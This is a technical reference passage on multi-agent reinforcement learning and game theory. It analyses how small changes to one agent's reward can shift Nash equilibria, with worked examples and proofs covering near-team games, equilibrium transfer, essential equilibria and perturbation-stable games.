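### How much agent 2 can gain

Suppose the agents are in a Nash equilibrium (π₁, π₂) when agent 2's reward function changes by at most δ. Let π₂′ be any other policy for agent 2, and write V₂ and V₂′ for its values under the old and the new rewards. Under fixed policies, a value changes by at most δ/(1−γ), so

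V₂′(π₁, π₂′) ≤ V₂(π₁, π₂′) + δ/(1−γ)

≤ V₂(π₁, π₂) + δ/(1−γ)

≤ V₂′(π₁, π₂) + 2δ/(1−γ).

The middle step holds because π₂ was a best response under the old rewards. The outer steps apply the bound on values, once to the new policy and once to the old one. Agent 2 can therefore gain at most 2δ/(1−γ) by deviating, the same bound as for a single agent, so the old equilibrium is a 2δ/(1−γ)-equilibrium of the new game.

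Agent 1 has the same reward function and faces the same policy as before, so it is still playing an exact best response, and only agent 2 may gain by deviating. If several agents' rewards change, the argument applies to each of them separately, with its own δ, and each agent's bound doesn't depend on the number of agents. If the old policies were only an ε-equilibrium, the bound increases by ε.

The bound is exact in the worst case. Suppose agent 2 is indifferent between two actions in a game with one state, and the change lowers the reward for its current action by δ and raises the reward for the other by δ. Agent 2 then gains 2δ per round by switching, for a discounted total of 2δ/(1−γ).

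Most changes are less unfavourable, and the bound is easy to tighten. Shaping and constant shifts don't affect incentives, so we can subtract them from the change before measuring δ. The cut in robot 2's reward for going round lowers some rewards by 1.5 and doesn't change the rest. If we add 0.75 to all of the new rewards, each one differs from the old reward by 0.75, and the bound falls from 30 to 15. The actual gain was 2.6. For the fine of 9 with a refund of 10, the bound is 200 if we measure δ without subtracting anything, and 0 if we first subtract the shaping, which accounts for the whole change (calculations made for this reference).

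### Near-team games

Many systems of agents are meant to work as a team but don't have exactly the same rewards. Guo and colleagues study this case. In a near-team game (their term is "perturbed Markov team game"), each agent i has the reward

rᵢ(s, a) = r(s, a) + ξᵢ(s, a),

where r is a common reward and ξᵢ a private term that never exceeds κ in absolute value. The private term might stand for an agent's own energy costs, or for errors in the reward model that its owner trained.

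If κ = 0, all agents have the same value function, and a joint policy that maximises it is an equilibrium, since no agent can do better than the maximum. The common value function is then a potential function, meaning that when one agent changes its policy, the function changes by the same amount as that agent's own value. For κ > 0 the two changes may differ. Guo and colleagues define α as the largest difference between them, over all agents, starting states and policy changes by a single agent, under the potential function that minimises this largest difference. They prove that such a function always exists in a game with finitely many states and actions, so every such game has an α, which is large if the game is far from any potential game.

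If a joint policy maximises the potential function from every state, no agent can raise that function by deviating, so a deviating agent can raise its own value by at most α. The joint policy is therefore an α-equilibrium. The same argument applies to any other candidate function, with that function's largest mismatch in place of α.

For near-team games, Guo and colleagues prove that

α ≤ 2κ/(1−γ)².

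The candidate is the common value Ψ, the expected discounted sum of the common reward r. The mismatch between the change in Vᵢ and the change in Ψ can be expanded one step at a time. The immediate rewards contribute at most 2κ. The different next states reached by deviating contribute at most 2γ times the largest gap between Vᵢ and Ψ, which is κ/(1−γ). The remaining term is γ times the mismatch itself. Solving for the mismatch gives a bound of 2κ/(1−γ)², which is quadratic in the horizon factor 1/(1−γ).

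The detour through the next state is unnecessary. The gap between Vᵢ and Ψ is at most κ/(1−γ) for every joint policy, because the two differ only by the discounted sum of the private terms. Let π and π′ be the joint policies before and after agent i's deviation. Then

| [ Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π) ] − [ Ψ(π′) − Ψ(π) ] | ≤ | Vᵢ(π′) − Ψ(π′) | + | Vᵢ(π) − Ψ(π) | ≤ 2κ/(1−γ).

So α ≤ 2κ/(1−γ). This shorter derivation was made for this reference and uses the same potential function and an inequality from Guo and colleagues' proof. With κ = 0.1, the published bound is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 2,000 at γ = 0.99, while the shorter derivation gives 2 and 20. If the common reward lies between 0 and 1, each agent's reward spans a range of at most 1.2, so at γ = 0.9 no deviation can gain more than 12. The published bound of 20 therefore excludes nothing, but the bound of 2 guarantees that under a policy that is best for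 the team, no agent can gain more than a sixth of that maximum by deviating.

Guo and colleagues suspected their bound on α was loose and also estimated α numerically. They considered only potential functions that are the discounted sum of some reward, and searched for the reward with the smallest mismatch. The search has one constraint for every pair of policies, and there are infinitely many pairs, so their algorithm samples policies at random. In the test game, three players vote on a project. Each player gets 1 if at least half approve. Each also has a private preference for approving when excitement is high and disapproving when it is low, and a small private penalty for approving. With their perturbation parameter set to 0.1, the estimate of α grew much more slowly with γ than the bound did.

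A bound with a single horizon factor also grows more slowly, so it probably accounts for part of the gap. The comparison is complicated because the parameter in the test game isn't the κ of the theorem. Guo and colleagues multiply it by ten for the preference term, so the first player's private reward reaches 1 (a calculation made for this reference). Taken literally, the published bound for this game at γ = 0.9 is then 200 rather than 20, so the estimate is even further below the bound than it would be if the parameter were κ.

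If two agents share the reward r and agent 2's reward then changes by at most δ, the result is a near-team game. With r as the common reward, agent 2's private term is at most δ in size, and the old team policy is a 2δ/(1−γ)-equilibrium, as before. The analysis also works with a common reward halfway between the two agents' rewards. Each agent then has a private term of at most δ/2 in size, and the joint policy that is best for the halfway reward is a δ/(1−γ)-equilibrium (a calculation made for this reference). This halves the worst-case incentive to deviate, but agent 1 may now have some reason to deviate too. An operator who controls both agents could use the halfway reward when retraining them after such a change.

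### Reusing an old equilibrium

An old equilibrium may be good enough to keep if agents would gain little by deviating from it. *Accelerating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Equilibrium Transfer* (Hu, Gao and An, 2014) builds a learning method on this idea. Each time the agents visit a state, methods such as Nash Q-learning solve a one-shot game whose payoffs are the agents' current Q-values. Even in a small grid world with two agents, this means solving around 10,000 games per state before learning converges, and no efficient algorithm is known for finding Nash equilibria. But each visit updates only the Q-values for the joint action just taken, so successive games at a state are nearly the same.

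Hu and colleagues also checked how often successive games had nearly the same equilibrium. They ran Nash Q-learning and four versions of a related method in two grid worlds for 500 episodes, and counted two equilibria as similar if the distance between their action probabilities was below 0.01. In most sampled states, 20% to 90% of successive games had similar equilibria. The low figures came from states the agents rarely visited. When the agents explored constantly and visited all states about equally often, the share was above 70% in every sampled state.

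Hu and colleagues' method keeps the last equilibrium for each state. At the next visit, it computes the transfer loss, the most that any agent could gain by deviating from the old equilibrium in the new game. If this loss is small enough, the agents reuse the old equilibrium; otherwise, they compute a new one. Checking for profitable deviations takes much less computation than finding an equilibrium. In tests that included grid worlds and a simple soccer game, the method cut learning time by up to 96.7%, and the agents earned higher average rewards than without transfer. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some of the algorithms that use the method still converge to an equilibrium policy.

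In these experiments the reward functions stayed fixed and only the agents' estimates changed, in small steps. Redesigning a reward function can change the payoffs much more at once. Amatya and colleagues consider equilibrium transfer of limited use when goals or reward structures differ significantly, which is consistent with the bound on the gain growing in proportion to δ. But the transfer loss may be small even after a large change, as with shaping, so it makes sense to compute it before discarding the old policies.

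A more cautious option is to use the old solution only as a starting point. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) does this in a program that plans ahead by solving many small games. The payoffs of these games change whenever the program updates its estimates of how good the final positions are. For each action, the solver keeps a running total of regret, which is how much better that action would have done than what the solver actually played. When the payoffs change, the solver continues from the old regrets without converting them to the new payoffs. The resulting strategies still form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the new game. This approach builds on earlier work by Brown and Sandholm.

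### Small gains and distant policies

Hu and colleagues use two notions of closeness. In their preliminary study they measured the distance between successive equilibria, but their method bases its decisions on the gain from deviating. The distance can be large even when the gain is tiny, as in a one-shot game from Candogan and colleagues. Agent 2 picks a row and agent 1 picks a column. Each cell lists agent 2's payoff and then agent 1's, and θ is small and positive.

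| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 2 plays B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents play B. Replacing θ with −θ in agent 2's payoff changes a single cell by 2θ. If both agents still play B, agent 2 can gain θ by switching to A, while agent 1 can't gain by switching. For θ = 0.01, the old equilibrium is a 0.01-equilibrium of the new game, so the change is very small when measured by the incentive to deviate.

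In the new game's only equilibrium, agent 2 plays A with probability 2/3. It never played A in the original equilibrium, so its policy has moved by a total variation distance of 2/3. This distance is the same for every small θ, so making the reward change smaller doesn't bring the two equilibria closer. Agent 2's payoff falls only from 0.01 to 0, while agent 1's falls from 2 to 2/3 (payoffs calculated for this reference), even though agent 1's rewards did not change.

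## Why a small reward change can move equilibrium policies a long way

In the new equilibrium of that last game, agent 2 plays A two thirds of the time because that mixture gives agent 1's two actions the same expected reward. An agent randomises only between actions with equal expected reward, so when both agents mix two actions, each agent's probabilities must keep the other indifferent. Changing agent 2's rewards therefore changes agent 1's policy.

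### Mixed equilibria

Matching pennies isolates this effect. Each agent shows one side of a coin. Agent 1 wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't, and agent 2's payoff is the negative of agent 1's. In the only equilibrium, each agent shows Heads half the time. Suppose agent 2's payoff for showing Tails when agent 1 shows Heads rises from 1 to 1 + x. Each cell lists agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

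| | Agent 2 shows Heads | Agent 2 shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shows Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 + x |
| Agent 1 shows Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let p be agent 1's probability of Heads. Agent 2 then expects

from Heads: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p,

from Tails: (1 + x)p − (1 − p) = (2 + x)p − 1.

The two are equal when p = 2/(4 + x). At x = 1, agent 1 shows Heads with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. Agent 2 still shows Heads half the time, because agent 1's payoffs haven't changed and that probability still makes agent 1 indifferent between Heads and Tails. So in equilibrium, a higher reward to agent 2 for Tails makes agent 1 show Heads less often, until Tails is no better for agent 2 than Heads. Agent 1's value stays at 0 and agent 2's rises from 0 to 0.2 (calculations made for this reference).

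The shift here is gradual, with agent 1's probability moving by less than x/8 for positive x. But the constant 1/8 depends on agent 2's stakes. If agent 2 originally won or lost s per round, the formula becomes p = 2s/(4s + x). A change of x = 0.1 then moves p from 0.5 to 0.49 when s = 1, to 0.4 when s = 0.1, and to 0.14 when s = 0.01. The same change moves agent 1's probability further as agent 2's stakes shrink, so no single constant bounds the shift for every s.

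The mixing also stops abruptly when x falls below −2. Just above −2, agent 1 shows Heads almost always, agent 2 still shows it half the time, and agent 1's value is 0. Just below −2, Heads is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 2 always shows Heads, agent 1 matches it, and agent 1's value is 1.

### When a small change reverses a preference

An even simpler game has the same kind of jump without mixed strategies. Agent 2 slightly prefers Left to Right, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1's best response is Up against Left and Down against Right. Agent 1's payoff is again listed first.

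| | Agent 2 plays Left | Agent 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays Up | 1, 0.01 | −1, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays Down | 0, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 1. If agent 2's payoff for Right rises from 0 to 0.02, agent 2 switches to Right, and agent 1's best response changes from Up to Down. Both policies move by a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. Agent 1's payoff falls to 0, although its own reward function hasn't changed. Until agent 1 switches to Down, it gets −1.

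The change had size δ = 0.02, and it could have been arbitrarily small if agent 2's initial preference had been weaker. A smaller change wouldn't reduce agent 1's loss, which is limited only by the range of agent 1's own rewards. For example, if Up and Left gave agent 1 a reward of 1,000, agent 1 would lose 1,000 (a calculation made for this reference).

A jump of this kind requires agent 2 to be nearly indifferent between two policies. The bound on the gain from deviating implies that, with agent 1's policy fixed, a reward change of size δ can reverse agent 2's preference between them only if their values differ by less than 2δ/(1−γ).

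The warehouse has such a threshold too. As long as robot 2 earns more than 1 for going round, robot 1 keeping the aisle can be an equilibrium. Below 1, robot 2 does better by entering even when robot 1 is there, and the only remaining equilibrium is for robot 2 to have the aisle. Cutting the reward from 1.01 to 0.99 therefore lowers robot 1's value from 30 to 20. The earlier cut from 2 to 1.9 had no such effect, although it was five times larger (calculations made for this reference).

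### Jumps in which equilibrium a rule selects

In these examples, the old equilibrium stopped being an equilibrium. The outcome can also jump when every equilibrium survives, if something other than the rewards determines which one the agents play. Gonzales and colleagues give an example with two agents who want to choose the same action. Each gets 1 if they match on the first action, α if they match on the second, and 0 if they don't match. For any positive α, matching on either action is an equilibrium, and so is a third outcome in which both agents randomize between the two actions.

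Payoff dominance and risk dominance are two rules from game theory for choosing among equilibria. Payoff dominance picks the equilibrium that gives every agent a higher payoff, and risk dominance picks the one that is safer for an agent unsure what its partner will do. In this game, both rules pick the first action if α is below 1 and the second if α is above 1. Moving α from 1 − ε to 1 + ε changes the payoffs by 2ε, but it changes an agent's policy by 2, measured as the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities. If the selected policy were Lipschitz in the payoffs, the constant would have to be at least 2/(2ε) = 1/ε. This bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no finite constant works.

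This differs from a threshold jump in two ways. First, α is in both agents' payoffs, so the example doesn't isolate a change in agent 2's reward. Second, agents already matching on the first action have no incentive to switch when α passes 1. Only the selection rule's output jumps, which matters if a program recomputes the equilibrium from scratch after each change.

A change in one agent's rewards can have the same effect. Suppose a planner assigns the warehouse robots whichever equilibrium has the larger total value. If robot 2 earns 2.99 for having the aisle to itself, the total is 50 with robot 1 in the aisle and 49.9 with robot 2 in it, so the planner gives the aisle to robot 1. Raising robot 2's reward to 3.01 increases the 49.9 to 50.1, so the planner gives the aisle to robot 2 instead, and robot 1's value drops from 30 to 20 (a calculation made for this reference).

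Gonzales and colleagues attribute the instability to having several equilibria rather than to any particular selection rule. This is too strong for their own example, where a rule that always picks the first action never jumps, but it holds for a slightly larger family of games in which the reward for matching on the first action is β instead of 1. At β = 1 and α = −0.1, the only equilibrium is for both agents to play the first action. If α rises to 1 and β then falls to −0.1, the only equilibrium is for both to play the second. As long as β is positive, no other equilibrium touches the one on the first action, so a rule that changes gradually has to stay there. When β drops below 0, that equilibrium disappears and any rule has to jump (also calculated for this reference).

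### Jumps between unique equilibria

A unique equilibrium doesn't prevent jumps either, even under a looser definition called coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a shared device, such as a traffic light, draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its part. The distribution of joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead of following the device. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each agent's action is drawn independently. Coarse correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

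*Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the two games below to show that the values of such equilibria are not stable (Lemma 19). Stability matters for the paper's learning algorithm, which keeps an upper estimate of the Q-values for one player and a lower estimate for the other. The algorithm is for zero-sum games, but these different estimates make the one-shot game it solves at each step general-sum. In the two games, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 2 minimises its number in the original, so the table reverses player 2's signs to let both players maximise.

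| Joint action | Payoffs in the first game | Payoffs in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1 + ε, 1 + ε | 1 − ε, 1 − ε |
| Top, Right | ε, 1 | −ε, 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 1, ε | 1, −ε |
| Bottom, Right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

No payoff differs by more than 2ε between the two games. In the first game, Top gives player 1 exactly ε more than Bottom, whichever column player 2 picks, and Left gives player 2 exactly ε more than Right, whichever row player 1 picks. A coarse correlated equilibrium can't give Bottom any positive probability, because player 1 would gain by committing to Top, and the same argument rules out Right for player 2. The only coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore Top and Left, where each player gets 1 + ε. In the second game both comparisons reverse, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is Bottom and Right, where each player gets 0. The values differ by more than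 1 however small ε is. Xie and colleagues add that each equilibrium is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the other game.

Top and Left can each be read as giving the other player a payoff of 1. In the first game the giver also gains ε, so both players give. In the second game the giver loses ε, so neither gives, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Giving changes the receiver's payoff by 1 but the giver's own by only ε, so a very small reward change can reverse the giver's decision.

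The lemma changes both players' payoffs, but changing only player 2's is enough to make player 2 stop giving. Player 1 continues because giving still earns it ε. Player 1's value falls by 1, from 1 + ε to ε, even though its reward function and policy have not changed (a calculation made for this reference).

The instability was a technical obstacle for Xie and colleagues, because a standard way of proving that estimates are accurate relies on nearby payoffs having nearby values. Their algorithm therefore rounds its estimates to a fine grid before it computes an equilibrium. This leaves only a finite number of games to check, though it doesn't remove the jumps.

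### What continuity survives

One form of continuity, called upper hemicontinuity, does hold for every finite game. If the payoffs in a sequence of games approach those of a limit game, and equilibria chosen from each game approach some set of policies, those policies are an equilibrium of the limit game. This is because in every game of the sequence, agent i gets at least as much from its equilibrium policy as from any deviation. Payoffs vary continuously with the agents' probabilities, so the inequality still holds in the limit. The same argument works for discounted Markov games with finitely many states and actions, with values in place of payoffs.

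For a given game, this means that any equilibrium of a sufficiently similar game lies close to some equilibrium of the given one. The jumps above are still possible because how similar the games must be depends on the given game, and near a tie they must be extremely similar.

In the game with θ that Candogan and colleagues describe, agent 2 never plays A when θ is positive and plays A with probability 2/3 when θ is negative. At the tie, where θ = 0, agent 1 plays B and agent 2 is indifferent, so agent 2 can play A with any probability from 0 to 2/3 in equilibrium (a calculation made for this reference). As θ approaches 0 from either side, the equilibrium approaches one of these equilibria, as upper hemicontinuity requires. The two limits are at opposite ends of the range, so the equilibrium jumps from one end to the other when θ crosses 0.

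The reverse does not hold, since an equilibrium of the limit game may have no equilibrium near it in the similar games. For example, agent 2 can play A with probability 1/3 in equilibrium at θ = 0, but there is no equilibrium close to that one at any nonzero θ.

### Essential equilibria

In *Essential equilibria in normal-form games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2010), an equilibrium is essential if every small enough perturbation of the game has an equilibrium close to the original one. Wu Wen-Tsün and Jiang Jia-He introduced the idea in 1962. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is essential, because small payoff changes move it only a little. At θ = 0, no equilibrium of Candogan and colleagues' game is essential. This includes the equilibria at the two ends of the range, because each is close to an equilibrium of the perturbed game only when θ is on one side of 0.

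Such failures are rare in the sense that every equilibrium is essential in generic finite games, meaning all but an exceptional set of payoff tables. *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs* (2018) credits this result to Wu and Jiang. Carbonell-Nicolau outlines the usual proof, which uses the fact that the set of equilibria is never empty and is upper hemicontinuous. By a theorem that Fort published in 1951, a set-valued function with these properties and compact values is also lower hemicontinuous at almost every point, in the topological sense of "almost". *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* obtains similar results for games in which the available strategies change along with the payoffs.

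This offers limited reassurance because it gives no minimum size for a harmful perturbation. The equilibrium of Candogan and colleagues' game is essential for every θ other than 0, including values so close to 0 that a tiny change makes the equilibrium jump. Exact ties are also common in real reward functions, unlike in random draws from all possible tables, because designers use round numbers, give zero for most outcomes and copy the same reward function to several agents.

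*Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action* (2020) studies this question in games played over time by a very large population, where each agent reacts to the population as a whole. It proves that if a deterministic strategy is the only optimal one at some point, it stays optimal near that point after small perturbations. The method doesn't extend this result to mixed strategies, because mixing requires several strategies to be optimal at once and a perturbation can break the tie. A mixed equilibrium can still survive with adjusted probabilities, as in matching pennies.

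Ties matter even more when agents choose from a continuous range, such as a speed or a price. According to *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025), an arbitrarily small change to one player's payoff function can destroy any equilibrium, because the equilibrium conditions depend on slopes and a tiny ripple can be very steep. In an example calculated for this reference, agent 2 picks a number y between −1 and 1 and gets −y², so 0 is best. Adding 0.01 × sin(10,000y) changes no payoff by more than 0.01, but it raises the slope at 0 from 0 to 100. The best choice moves by only about 0.00016, but the payoff function now has thousands of local peaks across the whole range, and a learner that follows the slope could stop at any of them.

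According to a footnote in the same work, this can't happen in finite games. That is true of an equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers its action, because it survives any sufficiently small reward change. But an equilibrium that depends on an agent being indifferent between actions can disappear even in a finite game.

### Stable sets of equilibria

A set of equilibria may be robust even if no single equilibrium in it is. At θ = 0, the whole range from 0 to 2/3 is robust in the sense that every similar game has an equilibrium close to some point in it. In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) asked which equilibria are self-enforcing and defined solutions as sets of equilibria. They listed three conditions that seem necessary for a solution. Later choices must make sense when the agents reach them (backwards induction), removing actions that an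 agent should never play must not invalidate the solution (iterated dominance), and equivalent descriptions of a game must have the same solution (invariance).

Definitions of stability differ in what they perturb. Strategic stability in the strict sense tests a set of equilibria against small mistakes in the agents' strategies. Hyperstability, also from Kohlberg and Mertens, is closer to the case of reward changes because it tests a set against changes in payoffs, including payoffs in equivalent versions of the game. *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas, 1990) perturbs the agents' best responses instead, and shows that the resulting definition satisfies all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. According to *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), Mertens later revised the original definition by dropping the condition that a stable set be as small as possible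 and requiring a form of connectedness.

Each connected set of equilibria has an index, an integer found by changing the payoffs slightly and adding up the equilibria the set breaks into, each counted as +1 or −1. Pahl and Pimienta (2024) prove that in two-player games played as a sequence of moves, for generic payoffs, a connected set survives small payoff changes in every equivalent game if and only if its index isn't zero.

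In the coordination game with payoffs β and α, both agents playing the first action is still an equilibrium at β = 0 and α = 1, but its index is zero. If β rises slightly, there are two equilibria nearby, a pure one with index +1 and a mixed one with index −1. If β falls slightly, there are none nearby. By contrast, the range of equilibria at θ = 0 shrinks to a single equilibrium on either side of the tie, so its index is 1 and a small change always leaves an equilibrium in or near the range (calculations made for this reference). This allows a reliable but vague forecast that, after a small change, agent 2 will play A with a probability in or near the range from 0 to 2/3. A more precise forecast requires knowing the sign of θ.

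The prospects for stability are better in potential games, because Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean show in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games* that the set of strategy profiles maximising the potential always contains a strategically stable set of pure equilibria.

### How a late tie reverses an early choice

When agents act in sequence, a tie between one agent's options can affect a choice made much earlier. Suppose agent 1 decides whether to stop or continue. If it continues, agent 2 either helps or hinders, and the game ends. There is no discounting. The change raises agent 2's reward for hindering by 0.02.

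| What happens | Agent 1 | Agent 2, old rewards | Agent 2, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stops | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 continues, agent 2 helps | 3 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Agent 1 continues, agent 2 hinders | 0 | 2 | 2.02 |

Under the old rewards, agent 2 would help, so agent 1 continues and gets 3. Under the new rewards, agent 2 would hinder, so agent 1 stops and gets 1. Agent 2's value drops from 2.01 to 0, although none of its rewards fell and one rose. After the change, the agents never reach the stage where the reward changed, so someone watching only the new behaviour would see agent 1 acting differently in a state where no reward changed.

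If an equilibrium didn't have to hold from every starting state, the old game would have another one, in which agent 1 stops because agent 2 would hinder. Agent 2 loses nothing by planning to hinder, since it never gets to act. This tie between its two policies comes from the game's structure, so no change to the rewards can break it as long as agent 1 stops. Wu and Jiang's generic result for payoff tables therefore doesn't carry over directly to games with several stages.

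Adding an earlier stage extends the effect. Suppose agent 2 must first give up 1 unit of reward to start the game, and both agents get 0 if it doesn't. Under the old rewards, agent 2 starts the game because it expects 2.01 in return. Under the new rewards, it would give up 1 and get nothing back, so it doesn't start the game, and agent 1's value falls from 3 to 0. Before the change, agent 2 preferred starting by a margin of 1.01 and agent 1 preferred continuing by 2, so neither early choice was close to a tie. The change reversed both because agent 2's last choice had a margin of only 0.01 (all figures for these games were calculated for this reference).

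## Conditions that limit how far equilibrium policies move

A guarantee against such reversals has to cover every state, including those the agents never reach. Several conditions on the game provide one. Some keep a particular equilibrium from moving far, while others ensure only that every new equilibrium lies near some old one.

### Strict margins

Suppose that agent 2's policy in the old equilibrium is deterministic, and that in each state, given agent 1's policy, the Q-value of agent 2's chosen action exceeds that of every alternative by more than 2δ/(1−γ). Then both agents' old policies still form an equilibrium after any change of size δ in agent 2's rewards.

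Under fixed policies, each of agent 2's Q-values changes by at most δ/(1−γ). The chosen action's lead therefore shrinks by at most 2δ/(1−γ), and the action still has the highest value. This means agent 2 can't gain by switching its action in any single state, and in a discounted problem that is enough to make its policy optimal. Agent 1's problem hasn't changed, so its policy is still a best response, even if it randomises.

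In the warehouse, when robot 1 is in the aisle, robot 2's margin for going round is 1, so the condition guarantees that the equilibrium survives if δ is below 0.05. The equilibrium actually survives every change of size up to 0.26. The condition is stricter than necessary here because it allows for the possibility that one action leads to higher rewards forever and the other to lower ones. In the warehouse, the aisle reopens after one round, so both actions soon lead to the same future.

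The required margin also shrinks if agent 2 has little influence on the next state. If I is agent 2's influence as Radanovic and colleagues define it, a margin above 2δ + 2γIδ/(1−γ) is enough. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this threshold is 2 when I = 1 and 0.2 when I = 0 (calculated for this report).

A wide margin protects the old equilibrium but doesn't prevent new ones from appearing. Suppose agent 1 prefers Up against Left and Down against Right. Agent 2 prefers Left by 1 if agent 1 plays Up, but by only 0.01 if agent 1 plays Down. The only equilibrium is Up and Left. If agent 2's reward for Right against Down rises by 0.02, Up and Left is still an equilibrium, and agent 2's margin there is still 1, but Down and Right is now an equilibrium too. Agents that learn from scratch after the change could end up playing Down and Right.

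Small reward changes can't create new equilibria if each agent's equilibrium action beats its alternatives by a fixed margin whatever the others do. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2018) describes a public goods game with this property. Two players each contribute between 0 and n − 1 dollars, and each gets back 0.75 times the total, so every dollar contributed costs its contributor a net $0.25. After all payoffs are divided by n, contributing nothing beats every alternative by at least 0.25/n. Both players contributing nothing therefore remains the only equilibrium as long as every payoff changes by less than 1/(8n), which is 0.0125 for n = 10.

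Larger changes can move the equilibrium by the maximum possible distance. If one player gets a bonus of more than 1/(4n) for contributing a single dollar when the other contributes nothing, it contributes that dollar. The total variation distance between its old and new policies is then 1, the maximum, even though the contributions differ by only a dollar, because this distance doesn't depend on how similar the actions are. The other player's payoff rises from 0 to 0.75/n (calculated for this reference).

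### Regular equilibria

Margins can't protect an agent that randomises, since it is indifferent between the actions it uses. John Harsanyi's 1973 notion of a regular equilibrium covers this case. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if every unused action is strictly worse than the used ones and any small shift in the agents' probabilities violates the indifference conditions to first order.

The indifference conditions are a system of equations in the probabilities. Let M be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the probabilities, and v the vector of their derivatives with respect to some reward parameter x. If M is invertible, the implicit function theorem says that exactly one equilibrium remains nearby after a small change, and that its probabilities move at the rate

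−M⁻¹v.

In the matching pennies game where agent 2 plays for stakes of s, let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 show Heads. The indifference conditions are

agent 1: 4q − 2 = 0,

agent 2: (4s + x)p − 2s = 0.

At x = 0, the derivative of agent 2's condition is 4s with respect to p and 1/2 with respect to x, so p changes at a rate of −1/(8s) as x increases, while q does not change. The determinant of M is −16s, so as the stakes s shrink toward zero, M approaches a singular matrix and the magnitude of this rate grows without limit.

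The rate is accurate only near the starting point, and the theorem gives no bound on how near. For s = 0.01 the rate is −12.5, so using it to predict the effect of a change of x = 0.1 lowers p from 0.5 to −0.75, which is impossible. The actual value is 0.14 (calculations made for this reference). An equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers its action is also regular. Its rate is 0, and the margins by which the agents prefer their actions determine how large a change leaves the equilibrium in place.

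The same method works for discounted Markov games with finitely many states and actions, with Q-values in place of payoffs, because Q-values vary smoothly with the agents' policies.

### Perturbation-stable games

Balcan and Braverman (2017), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, quantify both how much payoffs change and how far equilibria move. They study one-shot games for two players with n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. A game is (ε, Δ)-perturbation-stable if, after any change of at most ε in each payoff of either player, every Nash equilibrium of the changed game is within Δ of some Nash equilibrium of the original. The distance between two equilibria is the larger of the two players' total variation distances. Every game is (ε, 1)-stable, so the condition limits how far equilibria move only if Δ is below 1.

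The definition is a quantitative version of upper hemicontinuity, and it covers new equilibria, which a margin at one equilibrium does not.

Checking the definition directly would require considering every possible change. Balcan and Braverman show that examining the original game is enough, because a game is (ε, Δ)-perturbation-stable if and only if each of its well-supported 2ε-equilibria is within Δ of an exact equilibrium. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, every action that an agent ever plays is within ε of its best one, whereas an ordinary ε-equilibrium allows an agent to play a very bad action on rare occasions.

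For one direction of the proof, consider an equilibrium of the changed game. Every action an agent uses there is a best response under the new payoffs. Expected payoffs differ by at most ε between the two games, so each of these actions is within 2ε of the best under the old payoffs. For the other direction, Balcan and Braverman start with any well-supported 2ε-equilibrium and change the payoffs to make it exact. They adjust the payoffs of the used actions by at most ε, so that all of them are worth ε less than the old best, and lower the payoffs of unused actions where necessary. So agents that respond perfectly to slightly wrong rewards can end up with exactly the same policies as agents that make small errors in responding to the correct rewards.

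A game is t-uniformly stable if it is (ε, tε)-stable for every ε below some threshold. When rewards change by a small enough ε, each new equilibrium is then within tε of an old one, much like a Lipschitz condition. In one of Balcan and Braverman's examples, two players each choose between staying at home and going to one of several meeting places. Staying at home gives a reward of 1/2, and going to a meeting place gives 1 if the other player is there and 0 otherwise. Balcan and Braverman show that every well-supported ε-equilibrium of this game is within 2ε of an exact one if ε is below 1/6. So if rewards change by δ, and δ is below 1/12, each new equilibrium is within 4δ of an old one.

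### An old equilibrium can still vanish

Perturbation stability limits how far each new equilibrium can be from the nearest old one, but it doesn't ensure that every old equilibrium has a new one nearby. In one equilibrium of the meeting game, for example, both players go to place A half the time and place B half the time. Each place gives an average reward of 1/2, the same as staying at home.

If agent 2's reward for staying at home rises by a small δ, agent 2 will keep using both places only if agent 1 visits each with a probability of at least 1/2 + δ. Those probabilities add up to more than 1, so the equilibrium disappears. The nearest remaining equilibrium is 1/2 away, however small δ is (a calculation made for this reference). In it, the players mix between staying at home and one of the two places. This is consistent with the bound of 4δ because the original game had an equilibrium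 nearly identical to this one. But agents that were playing the old A-and-B mixture have to change their policies a great deal.

In *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues use a stricter condition that excludes such moves. They require all ε-equilibria, whether well-supported or not, to lie within Δ of one particular equilibrium. If no payoff changes by more than ε/2, the old and new equilibria are all ε-equilibria of the old game. They therefore all lie within Δ of the same point, so no move from an old equilibrium to a new one can exceed 2Δ.

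Few games meet this condition. Neither the meeting game nor the warehouse does, since each has equilibria that are far apart. Balcan and Braverman object that the condition leaves out most common games.

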